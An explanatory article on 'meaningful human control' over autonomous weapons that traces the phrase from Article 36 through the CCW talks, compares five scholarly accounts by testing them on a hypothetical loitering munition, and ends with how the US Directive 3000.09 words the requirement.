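# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons, and the NATO task group on it (HFM-330)

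## Autonomous weapons and the origin of the phrase

"Meaningful human control" is the phrase diplomats, lawyers and campaigners most often use for the control people must keep over weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. The British organisation Article 36 coined it in 2013. Governments have argued since then about what it requires and have never agreed on a definition. Roughly, it means that people should keep enough understanding, time and power to make decisions about a weapon's use of force and to answer for it.

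Much of the argument has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block what many others support, as the news site Anews noted after the treaty's conference of November 2026. NATO members and partner nations do joint defence research through the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO). STO reports are not NATO policy. One of the organization's task groups, HFM-330, has worked on human control of AI-based systems.

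### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Only autonomy in selecting and attacking targets counts towards this definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or a radar signal, and the system compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of, for example, one type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, writes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*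 that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, rather than the user.

A weapon can meet the definition without artificial intelligence, as a landmine does in a rudimentary way. A weapon that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that somebody has already chosen, does not meet it. Nor does a decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject.

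The Reaper, an armed drone that British forces flew over Afghanistan, is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses each target and decides to strike it, however far away the pilot sits. The British government told Parliament in November 2012 that every use of the Reaper's weapons depended on a command from the flight crew, in an answer reprinted in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). By October 2012, the crews had released 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs.

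The Phalanx is a gun that warships use against missiles that have got past their other defences. According to the U.S. Navy, it can autonomously search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a threat, and then assess whether the threat has been destroyed. In automatic mode, the crew switches the gun on and can stop it, but nobody approves each engagement, because the missile would arrive first. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that protect bases or vehicles with supervised autonomous systems of this kind.

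A loitering munition stays in the air over an area until there is a target to strike. With some models an operator chooses the target, while others select it automatically. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites the Harpy as a deployed munition that searches a wide area and attacks without human approval of the specific target. The people who launch it know what kind of object it is searching for and roughly where, but not which object it will find.

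In an often-cited case from Libya, United Nations experts reported in 2021 that loitering munitions such as the Kargu-2, used in the fighting of March 2020, had software that let them attack without a data link to an operator. The passage, quoted in Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, mentions these munitions alongside combat drones and does not attribute any specific strike to a munition acting alone. It is evidence that the capability had reached a battlefield, but not of a known autonomous killing.

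The ICRC counts mines and close-in guns such as the Phalanx as autonomous weapons. Scharre and Horowitz thought that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because people are worried about what greater autonomy might bring later. Under the ICRC's definition, navies already have long practice in controlling an autonomous weapon, the Phalanx, and any rule has to take account of a weapon that hardly anybody objects to. Excluding such weapons would limit the whole discussion to future machines, leaving much less to look at when working out what control consists of.

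### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists describe the human role in such weapons in terms of a loop. The usual definitions appear in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban. With a human *in* the loop, a weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, as the Reaper does. With a human *on* the loop, also called supervisory control, it does both while an operator supervises and can override it, as the Phalanx does in automatic mode. With the human *out* of the loop, it does both without any human input, as a Harpy does after launch. These labels describe the relationship between a person and a machine, not the machine's intelligence; Scharre and Horowitz point out that a mine and a toaster both have humans out of the loop. The labels also don't specify how much the person knows or has time to do. Human Rights Watch therefore counted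 an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

### Three rules for any attack

International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, applies to every attack whatever the weapon, and most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns three of its rules. *Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting, and it also protects soldiers who are surrendering or who lie wounded. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. *Precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

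All three assume that someone is judging a particular case. A pilot about to strike a truck can consider what the truck is doing now and who is standing next to it. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to settle those questions beforehand, about a truck that nobody has seen yet. The ICRC concludes that when users activate the weapon, they must satisfy themselves that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, allowing for any changes they could reasonably foresee.

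Distinction is difficult because a target's legal status can change. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops is a military objective only while it serves that use, and a target profile for repurposed utility trucks will also fit trucks carrying fleeing families. People are even harder to classify, because a sensor may not register much difference between a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to aim. Warships, tanks and military radars cause fewer problems because they are military by nature and remain so.

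Proportionality requires the user to weigh harm to civilians against the value of destroying the target, without knowing how many civilians will be nearby or what the destruction will be worth at the time of the strike. A weapon may also prevent precautions by striking too fast for anyone to cancel the attack, or in a way that makes it impossible to warn civilians. According to the ICRC, a commander may be legally obliged to use a different weapon that allows intervention or a warning, if doing so is feasible.

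How much this matters depends on the setting. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, argues that existing law is sufficient, but it relies mainly on easy settings, such as a battle in an empty desert or a hunt for submarines. In those settings, a weapon with a modest ability to tell targets apart might comply with the law, and precautions taken during planning would be enough as long as the planning assumptions hold for the whole deployment. The article also makes the fair point that people are not obviously good at applying the proportionality test either.

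The ICRC describes present practice in similar terms. Militaries mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, with an operator watching. The two positions differ on whether states need a new treaty to keep it that way. The ICRC wants one, and points to growing military interest in wider sets of targets and looser conditions of use. Its standard of "every possible strike" is also its own reading of the law. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, since no human can make the assessment after that.

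### Article 36 and the fire button

Article 36 shares its name with the provision of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In April 2013 it published *Killer Robots* in reply to British policy. A defence minister, Lord Astor, had just assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note was harder to reconcile with that assurance. According to the note, it was only "a small technical step" from an aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

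Article 36 welcomed the minister's promise of human control and asked what it excluded. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so every weapon is under human control in a thin sense, and a government could keep the promise while permitting nearly anything. Article 36 therefore added the word "meaningful". It wanted a positive duty in international law to keep *individual attacks* under meaningful human control, and it named some minimum requirements, which it later developed into a longer list: adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects; a positive action by a person to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome. It accepted that an attack might include several target objects, but said control would stop being meaningful once a weapon was carrying out multiple attacks that each needed timely consideration.

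In November of the same year the organisation sent the CCW delegates a memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*. It starts from two cases that the organisation expected everyone to reject. One is a weapon that roams freely and kills without reporting back. The other is a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. By the loop vocabulary the second weapon is unobjectionable, since it fires only on a human command, even though a piece of wire could do the person's job. This is nominal human control, in which someone is formally in charge but lacks the time, knowledge or power to affect the outcome. Control becomes meaningful somewhere between the button-presser and a properly informed commander. To establish where, the organisation asked the delegates what "constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks".

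Article 36 then considered sensor-fused munitions already in service, such as the SMArt 155. These search a patch of ground for, among other things, the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and home in on the first object that matches. The commander chooses the patch shortly before launch but does not choose what the munition hits within it. Heat is only a "proxy indicator" of a legitimate target, since tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines. Any control comes from how the designers define the target, how large the area is, and how long the munition acts alone. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander can be expected to know what else is there.

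It seems to follow that the commander, who never picks the particular target, may have more control than the person at the button, who approves every shot. This differs from the idea of a human in the loop, under which the commander would have less control. It also made the question answerable with evidence. Article 36 asked states to explain in detail how they kept control over the weapons they already had, and warned that otherwise claims about better sensors and software would gradually justify using weapons over wider areas and for longer times.

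### Why the phrase spread

Six months later, in May 2014, delegations from 87 countries attended the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons. Meaningful human control emerged as a major theme there, according to the *Australian Army Journal* article. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks.

Part of the phrase's appeal was that it let delegates discuss what people owe when they use force, which does not depend on a forecast of what machines will be able to do. Until then the debate had mostly been about what machines should be allowed to do, and it quickly turned to what they would be able to do. Human Rights Watch had based much of its case for a ban on the claim that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because that requires understanding human intentions. Roboticists had already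 proposed algorithms that might help such weapons comply with the law, and Human Rights Watch answered that even then the weapons would lack the human qualities that the rules demand. Neither side could win this argument in 2012, because it depended on predictions about machines that were, by Human Rights Watch's own account, 20 to 30 years away.

UNIDIR, which credits Article 36 with coining the term, made much the same point later in 2014, saying that the concept shifts attention from speculation about future capabilities to established norms of responsibility. Its other reasons were that governments and publics could use the phrase without technical knowledge, that the phrase fitted humanitarian law, which already assigns responsibility for decisions to people, and that parties who agreed on little else might share its aim of keeping some form of control over all weapons.

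That last advantage owed much to vagueness. UNIDIR observed that some people take control to mean that an operator monitors the system and makes all the critical decisions, especially the decision to attack a given target, while others think good design and reliable, predictable functioning can be enough, even with nobody in the loop for each attack. Somebody who wants a ban and somebody who wants to field the weapon could therefore both sincerely endorse meaningful human control. UNIDIR did not consider this a fatal flaw, since the law of war has long worked with terms like "unnecessary suffering" that its treaties leave undefined. But it called the concept an approach to discussion, not a solution, and cited Paul Scharre's observation that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the May meeting.

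UNIDIR also noticed that people had begun to drop the end of the phrase. Article 36 had asked for control *over individual attacks*. Others now spoke of control over weapon systems, or over their "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A person can control a weapon system without controlling its individual attacks. A ship's officer who supervises a Phalanx for a whole shift, with a hand near the switch, controls the weapon system in a fairly ordinary sense, although nobody on board decides on any individual engagement.

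## What the phrase asks of weapons, operators and commanders

Whether the officer beside the Phalanx has meaningful control depends on what "meaningful" requires, which several writers tried to define from 2015 onwards. Five of their accounts are specific enough to apply to an actual weapon. They come from campaigners, from analysts who had studied weapons already in service, from arms-control researchers working with the ICRC, from two moral philosophers, and from a lawyer and a philosopher of science who wanted the rule to vary with the weapon. The accounts overlap, and their main disagreement is about whether anybody has to be watching when the weapon strikes.

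### A munition to try them on

A loitering munition is a good test because the user launches it without knowing which object it will hit. In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, the munition carries one warhead, and its seeker responds only to the signal of one model of truck-mounted air-defence radar. The commander sets a search area of five by five kilometres and a flight time of 60 minutes. If a radar of that model transmits inside the area during the flight, the munition dives on it. Otherwise, the munition crashes when the hour ends, at a spot the commander chose before launch. Nobody approves the strike, and in the basic version nobody can call it off.

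The radar is a relatively easy target because it is military by nature and a farmer's truck does not give off its signal. But the radar vehicle has a crew inside and can move. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise the problem of movement in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, using the Harpy, a munition whose newer model can search for up to nine hours. While it is in the air, an enemy may drive a radar from empty ground to the neighbourhood of a school or a hospital.

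So a lot depends on where the square is. The commander enters the same settings whether it lies in a desert that civilians have left, where patrols turn back anyone who approaches, or over a farming valley with villages and a school beside the road.

### What the commander has to know

In 2013 Article 36 asked states what control over individual attacks consists of, and in 2016 it offered its own answer. *Key elements of meaningful human control*, its briefing paper for CCW delegates, lists four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability "to a certain standard". *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a longer paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 for the same meeting, explains what each element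 involves.

A predictable technology, in their sense, functions as expected within limits that people understand. Reliability includes malfunctioning without causing a catastrophe. Transparency means that users can find out what goals and constraints a system was operating under and why it acted as it did, through an interface that suits ordinary users rather than ideal ones in a laboratory. The imaginary munition does well on all three criteria. It responds to a single signal, has a timer, and crashes where the commander intended.

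However, Roff and Moyes point out that a predictable weapon can still produce an unpredictable outcome, because the outcome also depends on the surroundings. The commander can be almost certain that the munition will dive on a transmitting radar and still not know who will be standing next to the radar. The user therefore needs accurate information about the outcome sought (including what to avoid), the technology, and the context in which it will operate.

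Roff and Moyes also require a person to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. If the commander's latest photographs of the square are 20 minutes old at launch, a strike in the last minute of the hour-long flight would rely on a picture 80 minutes old. This hardly matters in the closed desert. In the valley, a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour crosses the square in ten minutes, so the photographs can't show who will be on the road at the end of the hour. With the Harpy's nine-hour flight, the picture could be more than nine hours old. Neither paper specifies how old is too old. Roff and Moyes accept that it may be hard to say in detail how much of each element is enough, and that drawing the line is a political choice.

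The requirement for timely intervention is weaker than it sounds, because Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", on a timescale anywhere from picoseconds to days. Taken literally, the munition's own timer would count. A timer limits how out of date the commander's information can get, but it cannot respond to a bus that stops beside the radar in the fortieth minute.

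In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre were working on a project about autonomy at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A summary appeared on Just Security, a website about law and national security. They examined what supporters of meaningful human control had said and found three worries: that nobody would be accountable, that people would shift the moral responsibility for killing onto machines, and that weapons would run out of control. They then examined how armed forces use their existing weapons.

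One of the project's examples is a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, learns everything about the target from sensors and processors, and relies on computers to guide the missile. The project still counts this as meaningful human control. If it is right, control can be meaningful even when the operator has little time to decide and depends completely on machines for information.

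Three components follow from cases like this one. First, the operator makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon. Second, the operator has enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure the action is lawful. Third, designers, testers and trainers have done their work well enough for the operator to control the weapon effectively. Article 36 treats accountability as a separate component, but Horowitz and Scharre expected it to follow from these three, because a commander who decides consciously and with adequate information remains legally answerable for the decision.

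None of the components explicitly requires that anyone be able to intervene after launch. In the closed desert, a trained commander who knows the munition and the square would satisfy them. In the valley, the second component is the obstacle, because the commander probably lacks enough information at launch to ensure that a strike at any point in the following hour is lawful.

One objection to basing a standard on current practice is that current practice may not be good enough. Roff and Moyes leave open how far existing weapons should shape expectations, given that human control over some of them is already limited. Horowitz and Scharre argued that long-accepted weapons should not fail the standard, and they used the same argument against broad definitions of an autonomous weapon. Their argument is a reason to check a standard against the Phalanx and the air-to-air missile, but it does not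 help much with the Harpy, an existing weapon that not everybody accepts.

### Where one attack ends

The components also do not specify the level of command at which somebody must have control, which Article 36 considers the most important point. International humanitarian law places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer that its drafters expected human beings to exercise judgement over each attack. Control must therefore exist at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgement. A general who approves a campaign does not have this control, however careful the planning, and a weapon may not proceed from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

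Nobody has defined an attack in practical terms. Article 36 had already accepted that one attack may include several objects, but how far apart they may be and how long the attack may last are open questions. The imaginary munition causes no difficulty, since it has one warhead and one small square. But suppose a general releases 40 of them over a province for a day and calls this one attack on the enemy's air defences. The general has made a single decision, on information far too coarse to cover any individual strike. Roff and Moyes think autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack" in this way, and that requiring legal compliance cannot stop it, because the law would apply to each attack as a whole, however large attacks became. In their view, a separate requirement of meaningful human control would keep each attack small enough for a person to judge.

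Roff and Moyes describe three layers of control over an attack: before, during and after hostilities. Before hostilities, people design, buy and test the weapon and train its users. A weapon's predictability depends on its surroundings, so it should come with guidance and constraints on where to use it. But engineers cannot build in a form of control that nobody has agreed on, and Roff and Moyes doubt that engineers will build in control unprompted. After hostilities, people are held accountable, and expecting this makes them take more care in advance.

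Existing law connects accountability to control. A commander is responsible for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes only if the commander had effective control over the subordinates. Roff and Moyes want to treat autonomous weapons as tools, not subordinates, so that responsibility stays with whoever uses them. Roff has also suggested an analogy with the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who trains or looks after such an animal badly may be guilty of dereliction of duty, and the same could be true of the person in charge of an autonomous weapon.

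### Exchanging one limit for another

If a commander can't get enough information about the valley, there may be other ways to make the munition acceptable. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) describe these in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. They argue that control has to reduce or compensate for the user's uncertainty about what the weapon will do. In their view, the user needs reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific surroundings, and must exercise judgement and intent over the force used in the specific attack.

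Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into three kinds:

- *Limits on the weapon* cover the type of target, the search area, the duration, the number and effect of the warheads, and fail-safe rules such as self-destruction outside a set boundary. Users may also be able to enter a no-strike list of schools and hospitals.
- *Limits on the environment* keep civilians away from the weapon, with exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and with barriers and warnings on land.
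- *Limits through human-machine interaction* let a trained person supervise the weapon, intervene, and switch it off.

Most situations call for all three, and the right mix depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the users. Experts at a 2019 workshop in Stockholm worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with different targets, sensors and communication links. The exercise suggested that no single combination suits every case.

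In the closed desert, limits on the weapon and the environment provide nearly all the control. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a weapon aimed at objects might not need live supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other measures make the user sufficiently certain that no protected person is at risk. They name tanks as typical military objects, so a crewed radar truck presumably counts as one too. They expect weapons aimed at people to require a human supervisor or operator in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender at any moment.

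The valley is harder because nobody can fence it off. One option is to reduce the square to one kilometre on each side and the flight to ten minutes, which makes the area 25 times smaller and the time six times shorter. A commander might well know what is happening in one square kilometre for ten minutes. But the munition is then much less likely to find a mobile radar, and it loiters in order to find radars whose position nobody knows, so strict enough limits remove most of the benefit of its autonomy.

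The other option is to add a supervisor. For the imaginary munition this would mean a video link and an abort button. How much control they provide depends on practical matters, such as whether the operator sees the road or only a symbol on a screen, and whether a command arrives in milliseconds or minutes. Boulanin and colleagues would accept lighter supervision while a weapon is flying to its area and expect closer attention once it is armed and searching. They also repeat a staffing formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

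*N*<sub>h</sub> = *N*<sub>v</sub> + *N*<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here *N*<sub>h</sub> is the number of people needed, *N*<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles, *N*<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, and the final 1 is a safety officer. If the munition counts as one vehicle with one payload, it needs three people, and four munitions need nine. This would largely eliminate the personnel savings that make such weapons attractive, at least for weapons that rely on supervision.

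The enemy can also jam the link, and an air-defence unit has good reason to try. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on supervision against a capable enemy has to plan for losing it, with a restricted target type and a fail-safe that both work without a link. A military could program the munition to crash as soon as it loses contact, but the enemy could then defeat it by jamming. The military might therefore prefer to let the munition continue, and the operator would then be unable to abort the attack.

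Boulanin and colleagues warn in the report that keeping civilians out of an area does not release the user from the duty to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions. They also warn that earlier decisions, in design or procurement, cannot replace control at the point of use. They are firmer on the second point than the philosophers, who are willing to look for control at any stage from design to use on the battlefield.

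### Control with nobody at the console

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, begin by asking what it is to control anything, a question the other accounts mostly skip. They take their answer from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control", which concerns ordinary human action. According to that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is also the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go into the street and help a stranger but be unable to do it, because the process behind the behaviour, though part of that person's mind, does not respond to reasons. In a victim of brainwashing, the process may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the reasons are somebody else's.

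Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act. They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from this view. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

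The test for tracking is counterfactual and comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system tracks whether children are present at the target if it would register them when they were there and would not register them when they weren't. It must also behave differently when the difference matters to the people using it. Getting the right answer in the actual case is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It had done well on earlier photographs but failed when somebody showed it a husky in the snow.

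Suppose the munition flies over the valley, finds the radar in an open field and destroys it without hurting any civilians. If the radar had been next to the school, the commander would have wanted the munition to hold off, but it would have dived anyway. By the tracking condition, the strike was therefore not under meaningful human control, even though nothing went wrong. A record of successful strikes would not show whether the munition meets this condition unless the record included cases in which the commander would have wanted restraint.

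There are two ways to fix this without improving the seeker. One relies on the operator. "The system" includes people, so an operator who sees the school on a screen and can abort in time makes the system responsive, even though the munition itself is not. The other is to change the surroundings so that the hard case does not come up, as when the munition is used in the closed desert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists but may still be under control if road planners give it a lane without them.

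Tracing allows control without a person at the console. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable of driving properly at that moment but is still responsible, because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander who launches the munition into the closed desert and goes to lunch can be in control of a strike 50 minutes later, if the commander understood the munition, checked the conditions, and accepts the result as their own doing.

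This puts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven between two sides of a legal dispute. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell had each insisted that a human operator must make a decision close in time to every attack. Mark Roorda had replied that correct targeting procedures, such as NATO's, are sufficient. He argued that a weapon is under control if the commander deploys it only where it will behave as intended, and that if the commander deploys it elsewhere, it is clear who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in space or time. But they doubt that following the procedures gives a commander the understanding needed to make the assessments they require. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in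 that particular place, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy might tamper with its software.

The same person must also have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. Imagine that a munition's programmers know it cannot detect bystanders but assume that commanders will account for this. The commanders accept full responsibility for the munition, but a sales presentation has led them to believe that it avoids populated places. Everyone has acted more or less reasonably, yet no one meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap. It follows that designers have a duty to let users check what a weapon will do, and that training is part of control.

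On this account, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, has meaningful human control over it. The weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons, and the blame traces directly to the commander. So a ruthless commander could be in control of the munition over the valley, while a decent but badly trained one is not. This may seem strange, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept it. They consider meaningful human control necessary for the good use of a weapon but not sufficient, and the ruthless commander is guilty because of that control. Saying that a weapon is "under meaningful human control" therefore doesn't establish that its use is acceptable, although people often use the phrase that way.

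### A level for each use

As they stand, tracking and tracing would be of little use to a delegate drafting a treaty, since someone would still have to decide how responsive a weapon must be, and to whose reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini derive something closer to a rule from three common objections to autonomous weapons, each of which implies a role for people.

Human control is meaningful only if people fill three roles, each of which answers an objection to autonomous weapons. The first objection is that these weapons may violate the law of armed conflict, sometimes through mistakes that no person would make. People must therefore act as a *fail-safe*, stopping a malfunction before it becomes an attack on civilians. The second is that war crimes may go unpunished. A conviction requires intent or knowledge, and if a weapon chose the target, everyone involved may be able to show that they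 had neither. People must therefore be *accountable*, with enough control for a court to convict them. The third, based on human dignity, is that only a moral agent may decide to take a life. People must therefore act as *moral agents* and make those decisions themselves.

How much control is needed depends on how the weapon is used. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The scale is easiest to follow with the imaginary munition set up in five ways, one for each level.

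| Level | Division of labour | The munition at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | An operator finds the radar on video and directs the munition to it |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | The program lists several radars and the operator picks one |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | The munition circles the radar until the operator approves |
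| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | The munition dives unless the operator aborts |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks within the mission set at activation | The munition dives and nobody can stop it |

By default, every weapon must operate at L1 or L2. States may agree internationally on exceptions, in the form of if-then rules that Amoroso and Tamburrini call "bridge rules". The "if" part specifies what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level. A rule might state that if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles, and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, then L4 is acceptable. This would cover the Phalanx. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), which contains an earlier version of the proposal, allowed L4 for purely defensive weapons in general. The later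 article restricts it to defence against objects.

L3 may be enough when planners have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It may also be enough for weapons aimed at people, or at vehicles with people in them, in places without civilians, because the operator can check whether anyone is surrendering. Loitering, machine learning and swarming all make a weapon less predictable, so weapons with these features need control closer to L1 and L2. L5 is incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on area and time are so strict that a human is in effect making the targeting decision.

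At L1, L2 and L3 a person intervenes before each strike, so the weapon is not autonomous in the usual sense. The default is in effect a ban on autonomous weapons, with exceptions that states would have to negotiate. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the exceptions will reassure governments that want to keep systems like the Phalanx. But if agreement on an exception requires consensus, as in the CCW, a single state could block it and leave the default in place. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably accept that outcome. They want the consequences of disagreement to fall on whoever wishes to use the weapon, because nobody can be sure how such weapons will behave.

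They particularly criticize the idea that careful planning is sufficient, which they attribute to the Dutch government. Planning works when the planners already know that a target exists and where it is. A loitering weapon pursues targets that appear later, by which time the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold. They consider the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets within a box drawn by its operator, a borderline case. It does not loiter, so the operator must be fairly sure that the box contains a target, but the missile still determines what it hits. They add that the first version, which worked only in this way, did not meet the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had to have it modified so that a person could mark the target with a laser.

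A high level on the scale does not by itself guarantee much control. An operator at L3 who approves every target the program suggests, without the means to question any of them, has no more control than Article 36's button-presser. Boulanin and colleagues call such weapons autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". Amoroso and Tamburrini address this by adding duties on design and training. The weapon must give its operators information they can understand and an account of why it proposes a target, and the operators must learn where it is likely to go wrong.

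### The same munition, judged five ways

None of these authors discusses this munition, so the verdicts below come from applying their criteria to it, and several are open to argument. The last column adds the video link and the abort button.

| Account | Closed desert, no link | Valley, no link | Valley, with link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36; Roff and Moyes | Passes if the information is fresh | Fails | Passes if the operator has time to judge |
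| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Probably fails | Passes if the operator has enough information |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Passes, possibly without supervision | Fails | May pass, with limits that hold if the link fails |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if the commander understands the weapon and answers for it | Fails, except for the ruthless commander | Passes if the operator can see and react |
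| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Nearly everyone would reject the basic munition over the valley, and for much the same reason, which is that it keeps flying after the commander's knowledge is out of date. All five accounts also make control depend on design and training done long before the launch, and all allow the operator to be far from the target.

The authors disagree about whether a link to an operator would bring the munition in the valley under meaningful human control. Most think it could, if the operator is attentive, has good information about the situation and has enough time. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the link only moves the munition from L5 to L4, where it attacks unless a human objects, and they reserve L4 for defence against objects. An offensive munition at L4 still selects whom to kill, and people tend to defer to a machine when their only job is to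 object.

They differ more sharply over the desert case, where there are no civilians and the only people at risk are the radar's crew. If the crew climb out with their hands up in the fiftieth minute, the munition will dive on them anyway, and no one will be in a position to notice. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require an operator to approve the strike even there. Boulanin and colleagues share the concern about surrender but attach it mainly to weapons aimed at people, and a radar truck counts as an object. The distinction seems weak here, since being inside a vehicle doesn't make the crew any less able to surrender.

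Even this disagreement depends partly on what the commander knows. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a salvo of missiles that divide a line of tanks among themselves so that no two hit the same one. Strictly speaking, each missile selects its own target, but they place the salvo at L1 because a person has identified those tanks and ordered their destruction. If reconnaissance had shown exactly one radar in the desert square, with no chance of another arriving, the commander's order would come close to "destroy that radar", and Amoroso and Tamburrini might find it hard to explain why the munition belongs at L5.

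## How governments word the requirement

Most governments with a policy on autonomous weapons have written their own version of the requirement, and these versions set different standards. The United States wants people to be able to exercise judgement, while Britain wants them to be involved. China mainly objects to weapons that nobody can stop. Russia accepts the general idea of human control but wants each state to define it.

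### Judgement instead of control

The American rule is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version contained the same clause. According to the think tank CNAS (2023), the clause has been a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations.

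The US government avoids the word "control" because a person can have a lot of control over a weapon and still exercise little or no judgement. Its 2018 working paper for the CCW gives the example of an operator who can control every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. A person can also exercise judgement with less control, like the fighter pilot in Horowitz and Scharre's example, who leaves the guidance to computers but consciously decides to fire.

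This is a good reason not to ask for control alone, but a weaker argument against *meaningful* control, because in 2013 Article 36 used almost the same example of a person pressing a button to explain why it added the word "meaningful". The two sides agree about the example and differ more over "appropriate". "Meaningful" suggests that there is some minimum, whereas an appropriate level of judgement at the moment of a strike could be none.

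Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in 2026, notes that the American phrase has no formal definition. It cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgement changes with the weapon's surroundings. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department had missed a chance to clarify the phrase when it reissued the directive. The Arms Control Association, an American group, also noted that the phrase was left unexplained.

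The clause is about what a weapon's design allows people to do. A separate provision requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and within the law of war.

### Which weapons need approval

The directive does not ban any type of weapon. In 2023 a Pentagon official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. It requires senior officials to review the more autonomous weapons twice.

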